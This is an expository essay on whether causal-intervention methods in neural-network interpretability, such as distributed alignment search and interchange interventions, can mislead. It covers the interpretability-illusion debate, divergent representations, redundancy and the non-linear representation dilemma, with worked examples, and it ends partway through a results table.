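Let the base be (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0). Swapping the first unit gives (1, 0), which has no effect because nothing responds to that unit. Swapping the second replaces 0 with 0. Swapping both has no effect either.

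Now suppose we swap along the diagonal. The base splits into a diagonal part, (−½, −½), and a remainder, (−½, ½). The source's diagonal part is (½, ½). Adding this to the base's remainder gives (0, 1), so the second unit has a value it never takes when the network runs normally, and the output changes. The swap has turned a difference that doesn't affect the output into one that does.

A search trained only on outputs will tend to find such mixtures. If the swapped direction is at an angle α to the first unit's axis, the swap changes the second unit by 2 × cos α × sin α, which is greatest at 45 degrees.

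Makelov and colleagues also describe a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0), the diagonal of the first two units, gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. The two swaps therefore have the same IIA, even though the second leaves the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, at its base value.

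### Names and facts

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Kevin Wang and others had already traced how it does this. Some attention heads, components that move information between tokens, register whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this information to copy the other name.

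Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so information can pass from one component to a much later one without going through those in between. Wang and colleagues had found that one component in between, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8, contributed little to this task. The MLP is a block of units that processes each token separately. Its 3,072 hidden units feed only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation space have no effect on anything later.

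Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on new names and sentence templates by swapping the activation along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. A successful swap makes the model give the wrong name.

Besides the share of answers that changed, they measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. The right name's logit was about 3.5 higher than the wrong name's on average, which means odds of 33 to 1. A loss of 100 percent would make the two names equally likely, and a negative loss means the preference grew.

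| What was swapped | Preference lost | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0% |
| Whole MLP vector | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

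The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal in the two-unit example. Swapping the activation along it removes almost half of the model's preference for the right name, but most of this effect vanishes when the experimenters leave out the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers. Swapping the whole MLP vector slightly strengthens the preference. The two parts of the direction have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture expected from the geometry.

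The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part. (Some later component responds to every direction in the residual stream, so for this test Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if the three main name-copying heads ignore it.)

Using more dimensions didn't remove the problem. A 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP changed 13 percent of answers. When Makelov and colleagues split each of its directions into connected and disconnected parts and swapped all the parts, the figure fell to 2 percent. The same procedure in the residual stream lowered the figure only from 89 to 86 percent. They also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the preference than the direction in the trained MLP did, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned.

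For factual recall, they used the larger GPT-2 XL. They trained a direction to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", using activations from a prompt about the Colosseum. Such directions often worked, but the effect disappeared when they swapped only the connected part. Swapping the whole MLP vector also did very little. A related intervention imitated a method for editing facts in a model's weights. Without its disconnected part, this intervention scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

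Makelov and colleagues recommend checking whether an effect survives the removal of the disconnected part, and whether normal inputs vary along the connected part. They also recommend searching the residual stream, because every earlier component's contribution must pass through it. An experimenter should also identify what writes to the direction and what reads from it. They found that the expected earlier heads write to the residual-stream direction, and that this direction closely matches the one to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive. The cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

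They acknowledge that the MLP layer might instead contain two directions that really do carry name position but have opposite effects, so that swapping one upsets the balance between them. They think this is unlikely, because similar directions should exist in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

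### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the proposed check would also rule out good explanations.

Wu and colleagues use the example of the copying network, where everyone agrees that the third unit carries the input. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output depends only on the activations' component in that direction. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a connected part of (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a disconnected part of (0, −0.4, 0.8). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that the connected part alone raises it only to 1.8, a fifth of the increase, so by this check the third unit would be an illusion too.

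That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. A standard swap uses a direction of length one, and Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the connected part to that length. They say that rescaling makes the apparent illusion larger, but the rescaled swap here gives an output of 5, because it transfers the whole position along (0, 2, 1), which is all that the output depends on. For the suspicious diagonal, the connected part gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. The check therefore scores the suspicious direction above the good one without rescaling, and scores them equally with it.

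This is a good reason not to use the check mechanically, but the example is unusually small. It has only one output, so all connected parts lie on a single line. GPT-2's MLP has hundreds of connected dimensions, and some may hardly vary on normal inputs.

Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that inputs can vary a layer's activations in directions that have no effect on later layers, and that training does not push useful content out of those directions. A direction that carries a content faithfully may therefore have a disconnected part.

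They add that the copying network can be described in more than one way. If we take the diagonal of the first two units as one coordinate and the perpendicular line as another, the network computes x − x + x. The first two terms normally cancel. Swapping the diagonal changes only the first term, so a base of 1 and a source of 5 give 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this view, the diagonal holds one of two copies of the input. Makelov and colleagues describe a different rotation, which also mixes in the third unit and makes the diagonal the only coordinate that carries the input to the output. They accept that their labels for the directions are artificial in this small network.

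Wu and colleagues are not persuaded by the evidence from GPT-2 either. The model answers about 92 percent of the questions correctly, so they regard an IIA of 4 percent as a failure to find anything. They object that the preference measure can show a large effect even when the model's answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference drops by about half, but the model still favors the right name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to this task, so one that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The example is also not typical of their data, where the average odds were 33 to 1.

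The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this tests only the algorithm "return the source's answer", and that many directions could probably pass without working for any other fact. They also object to drawing conclusions from how activations are distributed along a direction, because this evidence is only correlational, like a probe's success.

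The two groups agree on much of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they found an IIA of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. They also agree that directions like the one in the MLP will be common. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues think an explanation should treat heads and MLPs separately, since researchers have found that these components do different jobs. They admit that their case for calling the result an illusion is much weaker if an experimenter may mix activations from different components.

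The two-copies description does little to establish separate encoding. On that description, the third unit's copy determines the output when the network runs normally, because the coordinate at right angles to the diagonal always cancels the diagonal's copy. The swap shows what the network would do if the diagonal changed without the coordinate that cancels it. If that were enough, a content could count as individually encoded in a vehicle whose ordinary changes never affect the output.

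### Activations outside the usual range

The state (0, 1) in the two-unit example is a divergent representation, a state that an intervention creates outside the range of the network's normal activations. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that interventions often produce such states.

Suppose the normal activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, with the source at (1, 0) and the base at (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoids this problem.

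They also measured divergence in Llama models for three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS on the price task. For each method, the altered activations differed more from normal activations than two sets of normal activations differed from each other. They caution that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

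Some divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect later computation. For example, suppose later layers respond only to whether a coordinate is positive, and the coordinate is normally 3 when another content is high and 1 when that content is low. A swap might combine "high" with 1, which never happens normally, but the output stays the same because both values are positive. The new value could still affect an intermediate calculation, so it might undermine a claim about that calculation even though the output stays the same.

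Harmful divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on the relevant normal inputs. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a layer has four units. Class A produces (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B produces (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). Three ReLU units come next, and the network outputs "A" if their total is positive. The third ReLU unit adds the layer's first two activations and subtracts the other two, so it outputs zero on all four normal inputs.

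An experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (½, ½, 0, −½), to the first B vector, which gives (½, ½, 1, −½). The two units that normally detect A stay inactive, the third has an activation of ½, and the network outputs "A". The experimenter gets the output she predicted, but through a unit that no normal input activates.

The same change can also have an effect that she doesn't see. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C, whose score depends on the third unit and on a signal from the context. When this signal is 0.9, C's score is normally −0.1. After the intervention it rises to 0.4, above A's 0.25, so the network outputs "C". If she had tested only contexts with signals below 0.75, she would have seen "A" every time.

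Their remedy is to penalize swaps that lead to unnatural states. For each swap, the experimenter collects normal inputs that have the values the algorithm's variables should have afterwards. She averages their activation vectors to get a target, h_target. DAS then minimizes

Loss = Loss for DAS + ε × [½ × (distance from h_new to h_target)² − ½ × cos(h_new, h_target)].

The number ε sets the strength of the penalty, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. In the two-unit example, the target is (1, 0). The diagonal swap gives (0, 1), for which the expression in brackets is 1. Swapping the first unit gives (1, 0), for which the expression is −½, but this swap has no effect on the output. A strong enough penalty would therefore keep the search from selecting the diagonal swap, which produces the misleading effect.

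On the price task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues also tried a version that drops the ordinary DAS loss and applies the penalty only within the subspaces for the algorithm's variables. On artificial data with ten classes, this version reduced their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99 percent. The directions it learned also worked better on classes that had not been used to find them.

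The penalty brings altered states closer to normal ones, but Grant and colleagues acknowledge that even a small divergence might activate a hidden pathway. They have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful. The target may also be unnatural, because if the normal activations form a ring, their average lies in the empty middle.

### When the search supplies the information

A swap might also succeed because the search method adds information that the network doesn't have. This worry arose with HyperDAS, which uses a second network to choose a subspace for each pair of prompts.

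Suppose the second network can infer that Tokyo is in Asia and has learned which subspace makes the model answer "Asia" for this pair of prompts. It selects that subspace for Tokyo and a different one for Cairo. The model gives the right continent every time, but the mapping from continents to subspaces is in the second network, and the model being studied might have no single vehicle for continents. Sun and colleagues mask the base prompt, which prevents the second network from responding to the question, but that network could still use what it learns from the source.

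A single DAS direction is much less able to do this, because the experimenter uses it unchanged on every pair, but it can still overfit. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on sentences with only two names, it did much better on those sentences than on new ones. The best results were still in layer 8, where the directions that generalized were also strongest, so overfitting had not let DAS succeed equally well in every layer.

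### How a content can escape detection

Wu and colleagues' results on name position also show how easily an experimenter could miss a content. When they trained DAS on one head of layer 8 at a time, every head scored 0 percent. The two heads that earlier work had singled out scored less than 20 percent together, while the combined output of the layer's heads scored about 48 percent. Anyone who tested the heads separately and counted only changed answers would have concluded that none of them carried the name's position. This supports Makelov and colleagues' case for measuring partial shifts in preference, although such measures can make weak effects look important.

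Redundancy can hide a content more completely. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to two people throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so a simple test that removes one rock at a time suggests that neither was a cause.

Suppose two units are both 1 when a pair of items differs and both 0 when it matches, and a later unit registers "different" if either is active. If the base is a differing pair and the source is a matching pair, swapping one unit doesn't change the output, because the other unit is still active. If the base matches and the source differs, the swap turns "same" into "different", as predicted. When all four combinations of base and source are equally common, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 75 percent, even though the swap fails every time a differing base is paired with a matching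 source.

Mueller therefore recommends both removing a component's activity when it is present and inserting it when it is absent. He says that such simultaneous causes have not yet been found in large language models, where several causes usually add up and each has its own measurable effect.

However, researchers have found backup pathways in language models. In GPT-2's name task, for example, some attention heads take over part of the copying when the main heads stop working. These heads resemble Clouseau's idle belief about the hotel, which is a backup for his belief about the train.

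A model might have two pathways that carry a city's continent to the output, the second of which has no effect unless the first is inactive. If an experimenter switches off the first while the model is processing Paris, the second takes over and the model still answers "Europe". She might conclude that the first pathway doesn't carry the continent. If she instead replaces its activations with those for Tokyo, it remains active, the backup has no effect, and the model answers "Asia". An interchange intervention can therefore find a vehicle that ablation misses. But swapping the backup's activations alone changes nothing, so she won't find the backup unless she first disables the main pathway.

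Mueller says simple ablation would reveal the main pathway but miss the backup. That is true if the backup only partly compensates. If it compensates fully, the output stays the same and ablation misses both.

An experimenter would have to change components in combination to find redundant vehicles reliably. Twenty components have more than a million possible combinations, so Mueller suggests building up sets one component at a time and testing on varied inputs. DAS avoids part of the problem because it searches a whole layer at once and can include two copies in one subspace if both are in that layer. It may still miss a backup that later layers compute from another token. The missed contents may not be a random sample, because networks may store some kinds of content more redundantly than others.

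A content can also affect an intermediate step without affecting the final answer. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder, and he survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

Something similar happened in a study of how Pythia, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The original analysis kept only components that affected the final prediction. It found a component that promotes the next number, but not what activated it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that component's own activation as the outcome. This time he found earlier components that detect particular numbers, then ones that detect sequences of numbers, then ones that detect increasing sequences.

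## Can these tests find any content an experimenter looks for?

The misleading swaps described so far depended on features of a particular network, such as a dormant direction or a backup pathway. But the tests might succeed on almost any network, whatever it encodes, because the experimenter chooses how to divide up its activations. Philosophers raised a version of this worry decades ago, when they asked what makes a physical object a computer.

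### Can a rock run a program?

On one simple account, an object carries out a computation if its physical states can be translated into the computation's states and occur in the same order. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, on this account, almost every object runs almost every program. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that a wall would count as running a word processor.

Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, for four steps. A rock lying in the sun gets slightly warmer every second, so it goes through four different states in four seconds. If we translate the rock's first and third states as A and its second and fourth as B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B. Under another translation, the same rock would run a different program.

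David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an object must have the right causal structure to implement a program. A program determines what would have happened from another state or with another input, as well as what did happen, but the translation of the rock covers only the four states that occurred. Chalmers also divided the program's state into several components. Each component must have its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The translation of the rock doesn't match the components to parts of the rock.

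Interchange interventions put this requirement into practice, but a theorem by Sutter and colleagues shows that causal abstraction is still vulnerable to Putnam's argument, at least if the experimenter may re-describe a layer's activations in any invertible way. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger version of the old arguments.

### A theorem with a lookup table inside

The theorem concerns a task, a network that performs it, and any algorithm that would also perform it. If five conditions hold, every layer has an invertible re-description under which interchange interventions on the network always have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The conditions are:

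- One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
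- The network already gives the right answer to every input.

Not every network meets the second condition. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, meets it with probability one when its weights are random and its numbers have unlimited precision. But ReLU can erase information. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, some different inputs produce the same activations, and an invertible map can only rearrange the information in a layer, not recover the lost difference between those inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to that network.

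An invented example shows how the proof works. A network receives two digits, a and b, each 0 or 1, and correctly answers whether they match. The algorithm stores a in a variable and answers "yes" if that variable equals b. We number the four possible inputs, so that 00 is 1, 01 is 2, 10 is 3 and 11 is 4. We choose a layer with two units and re-describe its activations so that input 1 produces the pair (1, 1), input 2 produces (2, 2), and so on. The first number in each pair will be the vehicle for a.

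Let the base be 00 and the source 10. Their pairs are (1, 1) and (3, 3), so swapping the first number gives (3, 1). No input produces this pair, so we can still choose which activations it stands for. The 3 identifies the source, where a is 1, and the 1 identifies the base, where b is 0, so the algorithm answers "no" after this swap. We therefore let (3, 1) stand for an unused activation vector that makes the rest of the network answer "no". We can choose a vector in the same way for each of the twelve mixed pairs, and every swap then has the predicted effect.

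The general proof does the same for larger networks and longer lists of inputs. It gives every input a different number on every coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the whole input. The third condition guarantees a vector for each answer, and very small changes to that vector don't change the answer, so infinitely many vectors give the same answer. The inputs can be listed, so the mixed states can be too, and there are always enough vectors for them.

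The re-description is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers for every combination of base and source. It requires only that the network be correct on ordinary inputs, represent different inputs differently, and be able to produce each output.

The theorem also applies to contents that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a language model correctly answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and an experimenter wants to find a variable for whether a question contains the letter q. She writes an algorithm with two intermediate variables, U and W. U is 1 if the question contains a q and 0 otherwise. W is 1 if U equals the correct answer, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm outputs "yes" if U equals W and "no" otherwise. For a question with no q whose answer is "yes", U and W are both 0, so the output is correct, as it is in the other three cases. If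 we then set U to 1, its value for a question with a q, the output changes to "no".

If the model meets the five conditions, it has a re-description with a vehicle for "contains a q", and swapping this vehicle reverses the model's answers as the odd algorithm predicts. The objection is therefore correct when the experimenter may use any invertible map, because the existence of a perfect match is then no evidence of which contents the network has separated.

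But the theorem doesn't apply to a network that gets some of the answers wrong, because a swap between two copies of the same input leaves the wrong answer in place. It also proves only that a suitable map exists, and gives no reason to think that gradient descent could find the map from a limited number of examples, or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others. It doesn't hold for linear maps either. A rotation applies one rule to all activation vectors, so it can't contain a separate entry for every combination of inputs.

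### What a search finds in practice

Sutter and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn such maps by repeating the hierarchical equality experiment with three kinds of map. The first used whole units, the second was linear, as in ordinary DAS, and the third was a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space in complicated ways, though each step can be undone exactly. They measured IIA on input combinations that they had not used to train the maps.

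With linear maps, scores declined in the later layers much as they did in the original DAS study. With non-linear maps, the decline disappeared, and both algorithms that compare the items within a pair scored nearly perfectly in every layer. So the claim that the network makes its comparisons early and does not keep them separate in later layers holds only for linear maps. The third layer still contains the information, but in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

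The algorithm that stores the identity of the first item, by contrast, scored about 50 percent with all three kinds of map, which is chance, even though the theorem suggests that a perfect non-linear map should exist. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1.28 million examples, and its score never rose above 55 percent, even on those same examples. When they trained it on only 1,000, its score on them rose above 99 percent. The map apparently had enough capacity to memorize the smaller set but not the larger one.

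The network hadn't erased the items' identities. Among 1.28 million random inputs, Sutter and colleagues found no two that produced the same hidden state. But inputs that gave the same results on both comparisons had moved very close together. Before the first layer, the nearest two such inputs were about half as far apart as the nearest two that differed on a comparison. By the third layer, they were about one forty-fifth as far apart.

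This failure counts against the broadest form of the objection. The experimenters looked for a content with a powerful method and didn't find it, partly, it seems, because of how the network had arranged its states. So a search can be informative even when the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, as long as the search can't reach every possible map.

The results for untrained networks are more worrying. With their most complex map, Sutter and colleagues got an IIA of over 80 percent, in the best of five runs, for the algorithm with both comparisons in small networks with random weights, which can't do the task. Simpler maps reached high scores only as training went on. The theorem doesn't predict this result, because it assumes the network answers correctly. A likely explanation is that most swaps create a mixed state, and the map can send that state to activations that happen to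 produce the right answer. The network's own wrong answers affect the score only when a swap leaves its state unchanged.

They also tested four sizes of Pythia on a name task like GPT-2's. One prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has a variable for whether the giver is named first or second. Only the two larger models learn this task in training. But with non-linear maps, untrained models of all four sizes matched the algorithm perfectly.

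Sutter and colleagues tracked the scores throughout the training of the largest model, which has 410 million parameters. The model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. Their most complex map scored almost 100 percent throughout training, so its score did not show whether the model had learned the task. The simplest non-linear maps reached perfect scores only later in training. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

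The training and test data in these experiments shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues then trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another. Even a complex map now failed on the untrained model, while on the trained model the non-linear map still scored 100 percent and the linear one did reasonably well. The earlier perfect match with the untrained model therefore seems to have relied on particular names, much as a lookup table would.

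### When the experimenters know the right algorithm

Another experiment suggests that new test inputs don't always expose a false match. The task involves six items in three pairs. The answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other two pairs matches as well. One algorithm has a variable for whether the first and middle pairs both match and another for whether the middle and last pairs both match, and it outputs "yes" if either is true. A second algorithm has a variable for whether the middle pair matches and another for whether at least one of the outer pairs does, and it outputs "yes" if both are true.

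Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use the first algorithm by swapping chosen units in its second layer and adjusting the weights until the swaps had the effects that the algorithm predicts. With linear maps, the first algorithm then scored nearly 100 percent and the second about 75. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. When they trained a network to use the second algorithm instead, the first scored about 65 percent with linear maps, and both scored 100 with non-linear maps.

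Suppose that only the middle pair matches. Both of the first algorithm's variables are then false, as they would be if no pair matched. If the layer held only the values of these two variables, no map could recover whether the middle pair matches. The non-linear maps must therefore have used other information about the inputs in the layer. The layer does contain that information, but the high score doesn't show that later layers depend on it when the network runs normally.

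This experiment is some of the best evidence for a practical form of the objection, because the experimenters had built one algorithm into the network and the non-linear maps found the other equally well, even on new combinations of inputs. But it also supports using linear maps, which identified the right algorithm both times.

Linear maps aren't fully reliable either. In the Pythia experiment, their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take to suggest that even a linear map may partly learn the task. A linear map will also miss a content that the network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. However, they wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a non-linear vehicle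 for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. An experimenter who allows only linear maps assumes that networks encode contents linearly, which may be false. If she allows more complex maps, she has to decide how much of a high score is due to the map, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do that.

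### A circuit that has to be rewired

In the theorem, the map supplies the missing structure. Geiger and colleagues' circuit for hierarchical equality is a small example. In this circuit, D1 is whether the first pair matches and D2 is the final answer. The experimenter identifies the algorithm's B1 with D1 and counts B2 as 1 when D1 equals D2.

She now wants to hold B1 at "different" and leave B2 alone, whatever the inputs are. She must set D1 to 0 and also change D2, because D2 has to equal D1 when the second pair matches and differ from it otherwise. So she cuts D2's connections to the first pair and makes it 0 when the second pair matches and 1 when it differs. To hold B1 at "same" instead, she sets D1 to 1 and makes D2 1 when the second pair matches and 0 when it differs.

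The right change also depends on what she has done before. If she has already set B2 to "same", D2 copies D1. Setting B1 to "different" then makes D1 and D2 both 0, whatever the inputs are. Geiger and colleagues need these complications so that the experimenter can make the two interventions in either order, as an intervention algebra requires.

To hold B1 at a value, the experimenter sets two activations in the hand-built network but has to rewire the circuit. Before she intervenes, no part of the circuit registers whether the second pair matches. Holding B1 at "same" changes what D2 computes, so that D2 now registers whether it does. The algorithm's predictions about the altered circuit are correct, but the intervention partly created one of the algorithm's two comparisons.

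Geiger and colleagues accept that the vehicle for "the two shapes are the same" is then quite abstract. They say it can't simply be a set of points in the circuit's state space, and must be understood in terms of the operations that would make the circuit represent this content. If the shapes do match, the operation that sets B1 to "same" leaves the circuit's behavior unchanged, and in this sense the circuit already represents that they match. By this standard, the circuit also meets the three conditions of information, use and misrepresentation.

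This stretches the idea of a vehicle a long way, because a vehicle interacts with the rest of the system, whereas a possible operation on the system doesn't interact with anything until someone performs it. The circuit therefore supports a narrower objection than the theorem does. Even when every intervention has the predicted effect, the separate variables may exist only in the set of changes the experimenter is prepared to make.

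### Could guaranteed success be good news?

Geiger and colleagues suggest that the theorem might count as a positive finding. They compare it with results in control theory and related fields, such as Conant and Ashby's claim that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". People usually welcome such results because they show that an agent which behaves successfully must have a certain kind of internal structure. Similarly, the theorem implies that a network which performs a task can be controlled through the variables of any suitable algorithm for that task.

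They add that the experimenter can change one variable without changing the others, and that on Woodward's account such control is the mark of a good causal explanation. So they are inclined to say that the circuit, like any network with a suitable re-description, implements the algorithm.

They also point out weaknesses in this reply. The operations may be too complicated for anyone to perform or even figure out, and Sutter and colleagues' experiments show that a search can fail to find a map that should exist. Geiger and colleagues also think that an arbitrary re-description is unlikely to predict what a system will do in new circumstances. If a child used the circuit to solve the task with shapes and faces, we might not want to explain her success by saying she represents whether the faces have the same expression.

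The reply is fair if an experimenter only wants to control the network. If she can steer it by changing "same shape", she has no reason to care that she could also have steered it by changing something else. But the reply doesn't help someone who wants to know which contents the network encodes individually. The same guarantee covers the letter q and would hold for every other network that meets the conditions. If success was certain in advance, it can't be evidence that the network encodes one content individually rather than another.

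### Several explanations for one small network

The tests can also run into trouble without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests pick out a single explanation when the vehicles are ordinary. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of the kind they were looking for.

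One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute this. One computes whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then checks whether only the first of these holds. Another computes whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, then checks whether either holds. These algorithms always give the same answers, but their intermediate variables have different contents.

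Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for exclusive-or against every group of whole units in the network. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100 percent in more than one location. They also started with parts of the network that could compute exclusive-or without the rest, then looked for logical steps that fit the activations. Many parts passed this test, and each had several valid interpretations.

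They count two explanations as incompatible if the explanations have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. The condition about different places is too strict for questions about separate encoding, because a content can have two vehicles, for example when one layer passes it on to the next or when the network holds a spare copy. An experimenter who then finds the content in both places has made no mistake.

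Two algorithms with different variables are a more serious problem, though they don't always contradict each other either. A layer with enough units could hold the variables of both. Each content would then have a vehicle, but a perfect score for one algorithm wouldn't show that the network uses that algorithm rather than the other to reach its answer. So these results give little support to the claim that an experimenter will find whatever she looks for, since Méloux and colleagues tested whole units, which gave them far less freedom than a non-linear map would. The results do show that an experimenter who finds a perfect match for one algorithm shouldn't assume that the alternatives would have failed.

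Méloux and colleagues consider no longer expecting only one correct explanation, and asking only that an explanation make good predictions or help someone control the network. This is close to what Geiger and colleagues say about the theorem, but the compromise gives up less here, because a claim that one content has its own vehicle can still be true if another content has one too.

### Who decides what counts as changing one thing?

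A test can also become impossible to fail because of how it defines an intervention. *What Is Causal about Causal Models and Representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) proves that one natural definition is circular. Under this definition, an action in the world counts as an intervention on a variable in a causal model if it changes that variable and leaves the model's other relationships as they were. Any model that fits the observations then passes as a causal model, because no action could produce evidence against it.

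Suppose someone believes that low barometer readings cause storms, since the two occur together. A critic pushes the needle down by hand, and the weather stays fine. The believer can reply that this wasn't an intervention on the reading alone, because it also broke the usual relationship between readings and storms. Under that definition of an intervention, no action that makes the prediction fail can count against the belief.

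The lookup table has a similar fault. We used the algorithm's output to decide what the pair (3, 1) stands for, so the swap counted as changing a and nothing else only because we had already given it the right effect. With DAS, the experimenter also uses the algorithm's outputs to choose a subspace, but she then keeps the subspace fixed and applies the same swap formula to every new pair of inputs, whatever the algorithm predicts for them. Some of those predictions can turn out to be wrong, which is how the algorithm that stores the first item's identity failed. The more freely a map can treat each pair of inputs differently, the closer it comes to the believer's reply about the barometer.

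Vehicles raise a similar suspicion. DAS looks for something that behaves as a state with a certain content should, so it may seem that the experimenter has to assume the content before she can find the vehicle. Geiger and colleagues agree that the algorithm helps to divide a system into causally relevant variables in the first place. They warn that if the rules for matching a system to an algorithm are too loose, we may make too many claims about what the system represents.

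But using a content to look for a vehicle doesn't commit the experimenter to that content once she has found something. When DAS found the subspace for entailment in BERT, it gave a list of directions that anyone could examine without mentioning entailment. A second search showed that the subspace had a separate part for each word, so the original description had to change. This was possible because the experimenters could specify the vehicle independently of the content they had used to find it. In the rewired circuit, the vehicle is whatever operation sets "the shapes are the same", so there is nothing to examine without that description.

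## Which limits on the search would make a positive result informative?

An experimenter who finds a subspace with the predicted effects needs to know how likely she was to find one even if the network had no separate vehicle for the content. Suppose she starts out 50 percent confident that the network has such a vehicle, and her search detects one in 90 percent of the networks that have it. If the search also gives a positive result in 80 percent of networks that lack one, a positive result raises her confidence only to 53 percent. If the false positive rate is only 5 percent, her confidence rises to 95 percent.

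Most replies to the objection limit the search or add a test of its result. A limit would answer the objection in principle if every search that obeyed it would fail when there was no separate vehicle. Otherwise it can only lower the rate of false positives, though that may still be very useful.

### Linear maps only

The usual limit allows only rotations or other linear maps. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks encode contents as directions or flat subspaces in activation space. The weak form of the hypothesis is that they encode some contents this way, and the strong form is that they encode all contents this way.

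There is some reason to expect a network to use a linear code, which stores a content along a direction, when the next layer uses that content. A single unit can compute how far a vector extends along a direction with a weighted sum, while computing whether the vector lies inside a circle takes several units. But a network with many layers can use a more complicated code, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a simple one.

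Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a counterexample to the strong form. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single vector after each one, to repeat sequences from memory. Each sequence had up to nine symbols, chosen from 30. Even the smallest networks repeated 95 percent of new sequences without a mistake.

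Csordás and colleagues first used a version of DAS to look for a separate subspace for the symbol at each position. For example, if the right answer after a swap was "b d a c", the base might supply "d" and "c" and the source "b" and "a", with random symbols everywhere else. They then looked for subspaces that hold pairs of neighboring symbols. Neither search worked in the smallest networks, so they tried a third intervention, based on magnitude. The table gives the percentage of interventions that produced the predicted sequence.

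| Units in the network | Subspace for each symbol | Subspace for each pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
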